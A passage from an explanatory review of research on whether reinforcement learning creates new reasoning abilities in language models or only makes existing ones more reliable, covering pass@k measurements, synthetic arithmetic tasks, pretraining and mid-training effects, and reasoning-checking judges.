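The third rule is new but, like the two above it, removes a part that always has the same value. The last rule works differently, and the model never used it.

Qwen3-4B's ordinary pretraining certainly included Boolean algebra, so the model might have recognised the disguised gates and applied rules learned there. The last row counts against a simple version of that explanation. The rule in that row, absorption, appears in any introduction to the subject, but the model used only rules that it had needed during reinforcement learning, or closely related ones. It may still have drawn on a general familiarity with algebra that the small grammar model lacked.

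### Failing for lack of room

The token limit raises a different doubt about both experiments. The harder circuits need more steps than the easy ones, but the steps are of the same kind, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B was almost perfect when it had enough tokens. It probably failed on many of the harder circuits because it ran out. Measuring this would require running that model with a higher token limit and no further training. If it then solved the harder circuits one gate at a time, reinforcement learning would have taught it to solve them in fewer tokens, which is a narrower achievement than learning to solve them at all.

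The 256-token limit is unlikely to fully explain the pretrained model's failures in the grammar. If the five levels had equal numbers of problems, a perfect score on the easiest would have given the model 20% overall. It scored 17.5%, so on that assumption it must have failed some problems that fit within the limit. The chains it was pretrained on took random steps, and it had never practised working towards a target. On the two hardest levels, however, a model writing one contraction per line would run out of tokens before reaching the target, whether or not it had that skill.

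Learning to be brief still counts as a new ability when the sampling budget limits the length of an answer. It also takes some skill, because a model that skips a line has to compute the missing result inside its layers. But models such as R1-Zero write long answers, and for them the question is whether reward can lead a model to a method it would not have found even with plenty of space. The string functions come closer to testing this, since 8,192 tokens is ample for a few short strings. Their weakness is that Llama had been trained on nested code before the experiment, whereas the grammar model had not been trained on any combined step.

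## The view that the gains depend on what pretraining supplies

Some researchers think the two camps disagree mainly because they tested different kinds of problem. If pretraining covered a kind of problem thoroughly, the base model can already solve nearly all such problems within a few hundred attempts, and reinforcement learning can only make it more reliable. If pretraining supplied the parts of a solution but rarely the whole, reinforcement learning may teach the model to join them. If some parts are missing, every attempt fails and there is nothing to reward. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argue that reinforcement learning goes beyond sharpening when it trains a model to chain basic skills it already has.

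To test this, researchers need to know what the pretraining data contained, but Qwen's developers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code they used. Several teams have therefore pretrained small models themselves. Abdulsalam and colleagues did so using their grammar and found that combined steps appeared reliably only if the pretraining data had enough contractions in a row.

### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

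Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used arithmetic word problems generated by a program. The program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity, such as the number of lions in a zoo, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. It then turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival, with a worked solution. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.

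They trained a transformer with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of these problems, each with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the model could solve nearly every problem in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if the result and every intermediate step were right, so lucky guesses could not inflate pass@128.

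They then ran GRPO four times from this model, each time with about 200,000 samples from a different range of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, all four runs raised pass@1 and none raised pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. The run on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage of training had included. The largest gain was 42 points. When the training problems had 7 to 10 operations, or 17 to 20, the reward soon levelled off.

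Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates capability under two conditions. Pretraining must have left headroom, meaning the base model fails on the task even with many attempts. The training problems must also lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it fails at first but sometimes succeeds. Training on such problems begins as elicitation, because the base model can already solve some of them. The new capability appears on longer problems that the base model could not solve in 128 attempts.

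These harder problems use the same additions and multiplications as the easier ones, but they take more of them, such as 20 instead of 10. The base model had never seen a solution that long, so part of what it then learned may have been to carry out more steps without making mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues use the result to reconcile the earlier studies. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while Yuan and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used invented tasks that it hardly covers. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to check without the pretraining data and can account for almost any outcome afterwards. If reinforcement learning produces no newly solved problems, one can say either that the base model had nothing left to learn or that the remaining problems were too hard. For example, Qwen2.5-7B had room to improve on AIME 2024, but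 the version trained with reinforcement learning solved no new problems.

Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, found a similar pattern on AIME 2025 during reinforcement learning on the Olmo 3 7B base model. Noukhovitch split the 30 questions into three groups by how well the model did before training. The model started at 22.7% on the easy group and 3.8% on the medium group, and it failed every question in the hard group in all 32 attempts. Most of the improvement came from the easy group, and most of the hard questions still had no correct answer in 32 attempts after training. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

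### How much the pretraining has to contain

Zhang and colleagues also kept the reinforcement learning fixed and varied the share of pretraining problems that came from the hard end of the pretraining range. A larger share gave better models both before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was greatest at a moderate share. When a fifth of the pretraining problems were hard, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. The model made little progress during reinforcement learning when pretraining included almost no hard problems, and it had less left to gain when pretraining included many more.

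Other runs tested whether a skill learned in one setting carries over to another. Nearly all the pretraining problems were about zoos and had 2 to 20 operations. The rest were about schools and had only 2 operations. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, at every length. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve longer school problems. When they made up 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

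The paper recommends a share of about 1% as a seed for reinforcement learning to build on, which is still about 100 million tokens out of 10 billion. The lengths of the problems matter too. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range of lengths, and the model did well on school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. The same amount of text about only the shortest school problems had not been enough.

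If the model had seen only a setting's simplest problems in pretraining, it also needed to see that setting during reinforcement learning to improve much on it. When short school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, the model hardly improved on school problems if they were 1% or less of the reinforcement learning data. When they were 10%, its pass@128 on them rose by more than 76 points. Its performance on zoo problems stayed stable even when reinforcement learning used only school problems.

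### Which style of solution survives

Pretraining can influence how a model solves a problem as well as whether it can. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights from scratch on mathematical text and code, plus as many as three collections of questions with worked solutions. Each collection has a recognisable style. TinyGSM's solutions are short programs generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, OpenMathInstruct1's are programs in another format generated by Mixtral, and OpenMathInstruct2's are ordinary prose generated by a large Llama model. The team then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K's grade-school questions, rewarding correct answers, and tracked which style the models used.

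The models nearly always settled on one style. After pretraining on all three collections, the smaller model came to write almost nothing but TinyGSM-style programs within one pass through the questions, and its pass@1 rose most during that time. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. A stronger KL penalty preserved some prose answers and kept pass@64 stable, with about the same pass@1.

The most common style before PPO was not always the one a model used afterward. One of the smaller models was pretrained on one pass of TinyGSM and four of OpenMathInstruct1. Before PPO, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but it ended up using the TinyGSM style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the resulting model started with a similar mixture but moved to the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and its overall accuracy fell because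 its TinyGSM-style answers had been more accurate at the start. The difference in outcome therefore could not have been predicted from a survey of the two models' initial answers.

The outcome also depended on model size. The model with 1 billion weights, pretrained on all three collections, shifted to answering in prose during reinforcement learning, although prose had been its rarest style and its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at first. It still finished with higher accuracy than the smaller model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger network is better able to reach correct answers in prose, while a small one depends more on the simple structure of a program. If so, reinforcement learning favoured the style in which the model could improve most, rather than the one in which it started out best.

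GRPO produced the same convergence as PPO, but its training was less stable. A version of RFT that went back to the original base model for every round shifted the models only slightly towards one style, and they scored lower than with PPO.

The training did more than change style. Zhao and colleagues tested the larger models on MATH-500, which is harder than the GSM8K questions used for the reward. Models pretrained with OpenMathInstruct2 improved by about 10 points, for example from 33.4% to 43.6%. A model pretrained with TinyGSM as its only question collection rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. They attribute the larger gains to pretraining on problems similar to those in MATH. Both OpenMathInstruct collections contain such problems, but the model pretrained with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 gained only 4 points, from 8.6% to 12.6%. Similar problems were therefore not enough for a large gain, and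 the style or quality of the solutions may have mattered more. On recent AIME questions, the models showed little or no gain in pass@1, although pass@64 improved.

### Choosing a method and improving it

GSM8K questions are all of one general type, so a model loses little by using one style for all of them. Different types of problem may call for different methods. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with the symbol arithmetic described earlier. Working forwards suits problems that ask for the result, and working backwards suits those that ask for the starting number, though either method can solve both types in principle.

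They fine-tuned three sets of models on problems with 2 to 5 operations. The first set trained only on forward solutions, the second only on backward solutions, and the third on both, with the method chosen at random for each problem. All three reached about 80% accuracy on problems of that length. The table shows accuracy on problems with 6 to 9 operations.

| Method in the SFT examples | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning on 2–5 operations (%) | After reinforcement learning on 6–9 operations (%) |
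|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The models that knew both methods learned within about 40 steps to match the method to the type of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection. A model that picks between two methods at random will usually choose the right one within a few attempts, so this part of the gain is elicitation. The models then kept improving because they became more accurate at carrying out each method on long problems. This second process, strategy improvement, occurred only when the reinforcement learning problems were harder than the SFT problems.

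A habit can also seem to spread for its own sake when reinforcement learning is selecting it because it suits the training problems. When 75% or 90% of those problems asked for the result, the models used forward reasoning in about the same proportion of their answers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that backtracking became more common in DeepSeek's models for a similar reason.

None of the models invented a method. The forward-only models give the fairest test, because working backwards would have brought them far more reward. They solved 10.7% of the longer problems that asked for the starting number, so they did receive some reward. After reinforcement learning they solved 11.0%. These runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and trained only a small set of added weights, so training for longer or training more of the weights might still produce a new method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues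 call this perhaps the most important question their work leaves open.

Even selection depended on the training settings. With a learning rate five times higher, the models with both methods scored 51% to 54% in three of the four configurations tried, about the same as a model with one method. They may have ended up using a single method for everything, much as Zhao and colleagues saw with solution styles.

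### Why Qwen improved more than Llama

In these experiments, researchers put the useful methods into the model on purpose. Publicly released base models also differ in the habits they bring to reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared Qwen2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, the number puzzle. They looked for four habits in the models' answers:

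- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, or giving up on an approach that isn't working;
- setting subgoals;
- working backwards from the target.

Qwen already did these things before training and improved far more under reinforcement learning than Llama, which did not.

The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the difference. Gandhi and colleagues therefore trained Llama further on text selected to contain more of these habits. Llama then improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had. This is much better evidence that what a model learns before reinforcement learning affects how much it gains. The four habits may not explain the whole effect, because text rich in checking and backtracking may be useful in other ways. Gandhi and colleagues also warn that the important habits probably vary by task. Backtracking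 and verification mattered most in Countdown, but programming or creative writing may depend on others.

Mid-training can have a similar effect. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of *OctoThinker*, Llama models mid-trained on structured reasoning data matched stronger Qwen models after reinforcement learning. Lambert says that including reasoning traces in mid-training is crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well.

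### Dividing a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning

If both stages help, developers have to decide how much computation to give each one. Zhang and colleagues compared them by converting reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Running a network forwards over one token takes about 2 arithmetic operations per weight, and computing the gradient takes about 4 more, so a token of next-token training costs 6. A token of GRPO costs 10: 2 to generate it, 2 to run the reference copy and 6 for the update. With $N$ questions, $r$ rollouts per question and $L$ tokens per rollout, the equivalent is

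$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \frac{10}{6}\, N r L = \frac{5}{3}\, N r L.$$

For 102,400 questions with 6 rollouts each and 2,048 tokens per rollout, counting the prompt, this comes to about 2.1 billion tokens.

They started from the model pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations and used mainly problems with 11 to 14 for both mid-training and reinforcement learning. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, giving 20% of the budget to reinforcement learning and the rest to mid-training produced the best pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving 80% to reinforcement learning was better. The paper reports that the best combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these longest problems.

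However, the advantage of mid-training did not hold at every budget or on every measure. With the equivalent of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128, the paper's measure of new capability, on the longest problems. The mid-training data also contained worked solutions to the problems with 11 to 14 operations, which reinforcement learning alone did not have. Mid-training may save a model the work of finding such solutions, which would matter less when there is enough computation to search for them. The plain-language summary with the ICML 2026 version of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* claims only that focused intermediate training "often complements" training from feedback.

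### Predicting the gain before training

An explanation based on the edge of competence is more convincing if researchers can locate that edge before training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements for doing so. Full-solution support is how often the base model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each step when the prompt supplies the right starting point for that step and names the operation.

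If a model can do each step of a problem and often completes the whole solution, reinforcement learning should mainly make its success more reliable. If it can do every step but rarely completes a solution, it needs to learn to combine the steps, and it may need examples before a reward can help. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs more supervised training first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings, adapting the task of Yuan and colleagues. F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds 3 to the first digit and wraps round after 9, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu trained three small models with different kinds of SFT, then gave each 150 updates of GRPO that rewarded only fully correct chains. The table shows pass@1 before and after GRPO, averaged over three runs.

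| Operations taught by SFT | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Gemma-3-1B (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed chains | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed chains | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed chains | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed chains | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

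All three models could perform F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models, but it raised Gemma's score to 47.6%. Qu later found the reason in the training logs, which showed that before reinforcement learning Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That could be as few as 6 successes in 128,000 attempts, but it was apparently enough for learning to start.

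Gemma's rare successes support the earlier explanation of why Yuan and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues got different results on combining skills. When a model never produces a correct combination on its own, a few hundred examples of combined operations can provide the first one.

The results give weaker support to primitive coverage. The models that learned F and then saw 300 mixed chains scored close to zero when prompted for G alone, but they used G correctly inside some longer chains. Reinforcement learning improved them substantially. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model trained this way ended up ahead of the one that had learned both operations separately and then seen 100 mixed chains. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not establish that primitive coverage improves on predictions from full-solution support alone.

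The remaining condition, that the model must succeed at least occasionally on the training problems, follows closely from how GRPO works. Even this condition is hard to measure in advance. Gemma initially scored zero on the test problems, which gave no sign of its later gain. A useful forecast requires sampling the model's answers to the problems it will train on, enough times to catch very rare successes.

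Ordinary accuracy after SFT can also be a poor guide to how well a model will do after reinforcement learning. Qu cites Kang and colleagues, who found that models with higher scores after SFT could end up worse after the same reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and the loss on unseen examples predicted the outcome much better. SFT can raise the score while narrowing the range of answers the model gives, which would leave fewer alternatives for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

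Qu also describes a study by Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved partway through pretraining. Reinforcement learning could improve both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k when it was applied directly to these checkpoints. When SFT came first, it tended to sharpen the distribution of answers instead. Many of the models in the pass@k debate had already been through SFT or distillation, so some of the apparent limits of reinforcement learning may come from that earlier stage.

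### GPT-2 with a newer model's solutions

RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* cites the quality of base models as one reason that reinforcement learning for reasoning works now. It notes that multiple sources suggest the method became viable only with models from about 2024 onwards, because a model must start with a minimum level of capability.

An experiment that Hugh Zhang described in June 2026 seems to contradict this. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, reached 24% on GSM8K. But its training included SFT on reasoning traces written by a newer model, so the result does not come only from GPT-2's original pretraining and a reward. The traces could have taught it both the arithmetic and the habit of writing out steps.

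Dividing the credit between SFT and reinforcement learning would require at least the scores after SFT alone, after reinforcement learning alone and after both. If SFT alone gives most of the 24%, the experiment is mainly distillation. If SFT leaves GPT-2 with only occasional successes and the reward makes them common, the result resembles what happened when Qu gave models 300 mixed chains before GRPO. Measuring pass@k after SFT would help distinguish these two cases.

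Worked solutions from a newer model could account for much more than 24%. TinyGSM reported more than 80% on GSM8K with small language models trained on solutions that GPT-3.5 had written. Zhao and colleagues' smaller model, with 150 million weights, is close in size to the smallest GPT-2, and it also learned to solve GSM8K questions from such text. The minimum level of capability may therefore depend less on a network's age or size than on whether its training text includes solutions it can learn from.

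## Whether the base model could already solve the problem

A transformer gives every finite answer some probability, so asking whether a base model "could already" solve a problem means little without a limit on the resources it may use. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) includes such a limit in its definition of a model's accessible support, which is the set of behaviours the model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. The paper calls post-training elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set. The set depends on the base model, how answers are generated and checked, and the computing budget, so changing any of these can change whether post-training counts as elicitation or creation.

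### The free-energy account

Li and Liu borrow their mathematics from physics, where free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy. For one question, let $p_0$ be the base model's distribution over answers and $q$ the distribution after training. Post-training then minimises

$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[E(y)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0),$$

where $E(y)$ is low for answers that the training favours. In reinforcement learning, the energy is the reward with its sign reversed. This gives the KL-penalised objective discussed earlier, and the best distribution is the same reweighting of the base model. For any two answers $a$ and $b$,

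$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the base model gives a correct answer with probability 0.001 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and the rewards are 1 and 0. The correct answer becomes more likely than the wrong one once $1/\beta$ exceeds $\log 500 \approx 6.2$, or when $\beta$ is below about 0.16. At $\beta = 0.2$ the correct answer is 0.3 times as likely as the wrong one, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 44 times as likely. A benchmark score can therefore jump even though training has only made an existing answer more common.

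SFT fits the same scheme if the energy is low for answers that are more common in the examples than in the base model. When the examples contain an answer that the base model gives with a probability near zero, the energy has no finite value, and SFT can no longer be described as reweighting the base model's answers. Li and Liu draw the line between eliciting a capability and creating one at this point. On their account, knowing which algorithm was used is not enough to tell whether training created a capability, because SFT on a stronger model's solutions can create one, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only elicit one.

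They distinguish between behaviours that ordinary sampling produces, rare behaviours that appear after many attempts, and behaviours behind a "barrier", meaning a series of unlikely intermediate steps. They acknowledge that accessible support is a diagnostic idea with no unique way to measure it. A simple calculation shows that the line between a rare behaviour and one behind a barrier is especially hard to draw.

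### Ten steps, each right half the time

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. On average, it completes the whole solution once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95%, it completes $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of its attempts. On a problem with twenty such steps, the same training raises its success rate from about one in a million to about 36%.

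| Attempts allowed | Untrained model solves ten steps (%) | Untrained model solves twenty steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 128 | 12 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 63 | 0.1 |
| 4,096 | 98 | 0.4 |

The untrained model could solve the ten-step problem if given 4,096 attempts, so by that measure training elicited the solution. With 128 attempts it would usually have failed, so one could say that training created the solution. The twenty-step problem counts as creation at every number of attempts in the table, although training changed the model in exactly the same way. It seems fairest to say that the model learned no new method but can now do something that nobody could practically have got it to do before.

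The method of sampling matters as much as the number of attempts. If a program could check each step and let the model retry the wrong ones, the untrained model would need two tries per step on average, or 40 for the twenty-step problem. Li and Liu therefore credit crossing barriers to reward combined with search, tools or checks on intermediate steps, rather than to reward alone.

That may be too strict. A model that practises on five-step problems at first succeeds once in 32 attempts, which is frequent enough for GRPO to work. If it learns to get each step right 95% of the time, and this carries over to longer problems, it will solve the twenty-step problem in 36% of attempts without any search. Zhang, Neubig and Yue saw gains of this sort on word problems longer than any in training. The free-energy formula treats each question separately, so it can't represent how practice on one problem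 helps with another.

### Guessing among a thousand answers

A model that knows nothing can also do well if it gets enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses uniformly among them is right at least once in 1,000 tries with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63,$$

so it would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems in one year's AIME benchmark, which combines two exams of 15. The model with ten half-reliable steps also scores 63% when it has 1,024 attempts. Pass@k can't distinguish a model that often gets each step right from one that guesses blindly.

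Language models don't guess uniformly, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. *Beyond Pass@k* gives a case where it was probably large. On a set of probability questions whose test answers had only 30 different values, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% by 8,192 attempts.

The paper proposes a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first model's pass@k rises to 99.9% and the second's stays at 50%. At τ = 0.8, the first model's Cover@τ is 0% and the second's is 50%. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$. At k = 1,024, half of that weight falls on thresholds below 0.07%.

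On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the starting model solved 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. After GRPO, it solved 22.7% and 12.0%. But a 20% threshold also excludes problems that a model solves through valid reasoning only once in 1,024 attempts. Cover@τ makes reliability part of the definition of ability, and defenders of the elicitation view dispute that definition.

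It is also unclear how many of the correct answers in the pass@k studies were guesses. Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning for nearly all the hard GSM8K questions they checked. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that its researchers read a random sample of answers and found valid reasoning behind most of the correct ones, particularly at larger k.

### Requiring sound reasoning as well

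A more direct remedy is to check the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. It uses the usual pass@k formula, but replaces the number of correct answers with the number that also have correct reasoning. If a model gets 10 of 100 answers right but only 2 by correct reasoning, its pass@10 is 0.67 and its CoT-Pass@10 is 0.19.

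There were too many chains to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion weights, distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, as the judge. It checked each chain three times for errors in calculation and logic, misused concepts and missing steps. The researchers plotted separate results for chains that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. They checked the model's verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

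Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The choice of measure made little difference on MATH500 and on AMC23, another competition set, where the base model soon found sound solutions. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. The researchers suggest this is because Minerva includes physics problems and free-form answers, while the training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

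Some of the base model's correct answers had clearly bad reasoning. In one AIME 2024 problem, it treated a rhombus as a square and still got the correct answer, 480. In another, about a tetrahedron, it wrote faulty formulas, skipped the final calculation and stated the correct answer, 104. It may have guessed, or memorized an answer published before its release. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended.

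### Whether the judge reads the reasoning

CoT-Pass@K is only as reliable as its judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges, including the one that Wen and colleagues used. They took 720 correct solutions to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and used a program to make small edits to them. The table shows the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted.

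| Edit to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash (%) | Qwen3.6 (%) | Wen and colleagues' judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number changed in the middle, final answer still right | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Final answer changed to the same wrong number throughout | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge's decisions. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges' decisions depended mostly on whether the final answer was right, though they accepted wrong answers more often when the reasoning agreed with them.

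A judge might reasonably treat one altered digit in a long solution as a slip, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether each altered number affected later steps. The judges also reject some solutions. Qwen3.6 accepted 61.6% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5 models and 94.8% of those from newer models. It evidently detects flaws in the older models' reasoning, perhaps obvious gaps like those in the tetrahedron solution. With 64 attempts, requiring sound reasoning lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for the older models and 4.1 for the newer ones.

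Wen and colleagues used an older model, on which the measure does have an effect, so their result makes it likely that bad reasoning inflated the base model's score. But the size of the remaining gap depends on a judge that misses many errors. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) uses GPT-4o to translate each solution into formal logic and classify its errors, so it still relies on a model for the translation. Invented tasks such as Zhang, Neubig and Yue's word problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check every step.

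### Why the curves cross

Guessing can help a base model catch up, but the curves can cross without it. Suppose a model can use two methods. Method A always solves 70% of the problems, and only method B solves the other 30%. Before training, the model uses each method half the time, and afterwards it uses A 90% of the time.

| Attempts | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 66.0 |
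| 2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 78.1 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 89.5 |

Training has made the model better at most problems and worse at those that need B. The gain matters more than the loss if the model gets one attempt, but less if it gets many, because with enough attempts the original model would also solve the problems that need A.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) generalises this argument. If every method is the only way to solve some problems, any shift between methods that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the hardest problems also depend only on methods whose overall success rate is below the model's average, the curves must cross. No loss is necessary if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen what a model can reason about, but the proof assumes a fixed list of methods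 with fixed success rates, so it doesn't cover a model getting better at a method, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues observed.

A model's answers can become less varied without lowering its pass@k. For a problem with success rate $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, which doesn't depend on how many different correct solutions the model writes. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with GRPO and with RFT. The correct solutions from GRPO were about 15% less varied in wording, but pass@32 was about 97% for both. Reduced variety lowers pass@k when a model keeps giving a wrong answer and stops producing the right one.

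*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) found this on a small share of problems. Yang gave 1,060 competition problems to four models trained with reinforcement learning, with 128 attempts at each problem. The two models with 1.5 billion weights, one of them ProRL's, were ahead of their base model by 7.6 and 11.4 points at k = 1 and behind by about 2 points at k = 128. The two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss.

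Problems that were equally hard for the base model could have very different success rates after training. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Each of the two smaller models failed to solve 33 problems that the base model had solved. More than half of the answers to these problems repeated the same wrong result, and nearly all of the answers ended normally, so the token limit did not cause the failures.

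Some of these losses are due to chance, but of 22 problems that ProRL's model had lost in a separate test, 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts. Yang then gave the model the beginning of a correct solution to nine persistently lost problems. The model never reached the right answer from the first 128 tokens, and it did so in only 17% of attempts from the first 4,096. In the arithmetic study described earlier, by contrast, the first piece of a lost solution made the model far more likely to complete it.

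Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and tested it on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem, and at 4,096 attempts they still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems. Only one of the four crossings passed Yang's strict statistical test. GRPO cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4. A version trained with SFT on reference solutions gave 8.6 different answers per problem and solved 24 more problems than the base model at 4,096 attempts. The SFT version learned from solutions that came from outside the model, so this isn't an equal comparison of the two losses.

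### Temperature, answer length and benchmark size

Reinforcement learning makes a model's token choices less varied, so using the same temperature for both models can put the trained one at a disadvantage when k is large. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, but this closed only part of the gap with the base model. The length of training also matters. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that, for a model with 7 billion weights, pass@1 rose during the first 160 steps while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly.

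Token limits can matter even more, because a program marks an unfinished answer as wrong. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the two smaller models, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits. At about 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers and the trained model in 12.2%, and the curves did not cross. The curves appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens, though the evidence was weak, and clearly crossed at 32,000, where the base model hit the limit in only 5.6% of its answers. Part of the trained model's lead under the tightest limit came from writing shorter answers.

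Taşaltı and colleagues show how large this effect can be without any training. Raising the token limit to about 65,000 increased a small Qwen3.5 model's pass@64 on AIME 2026 from 40.0% to 96.7%. If a researcher had compared a base model under the lower limit with a trained model that finished its answers, much of that difference would have looked like new ability.

One year's AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Even 1,000 problems may be too few to confirm that two curves cross. Yang retested four models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence, and all four models' curves visibly crossed those of their base models. Only one of the crossings was statistically significant, by a narrow margin, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

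Adding problems helps more than sampling more answers to the same ones, because a late loss depends on a few percent of the problems. Yang calculated that one comparison, using about a million answers in total, would detect a real loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems but only 49% of the time with 1,000.

### A test that both sides could accept

The people who disagree about elicitation and creation could settle much of the dispute by agreeing on a procedure before anyone trains a model:

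1. Write several thousand new problems of different lengths, with too many possible answers to guess and with steps that a program can check.
2. Fix the number of attempts and the token limit. Choose the best temperature for each model at each k, using other problems, and report how often each model runs out of tokens.
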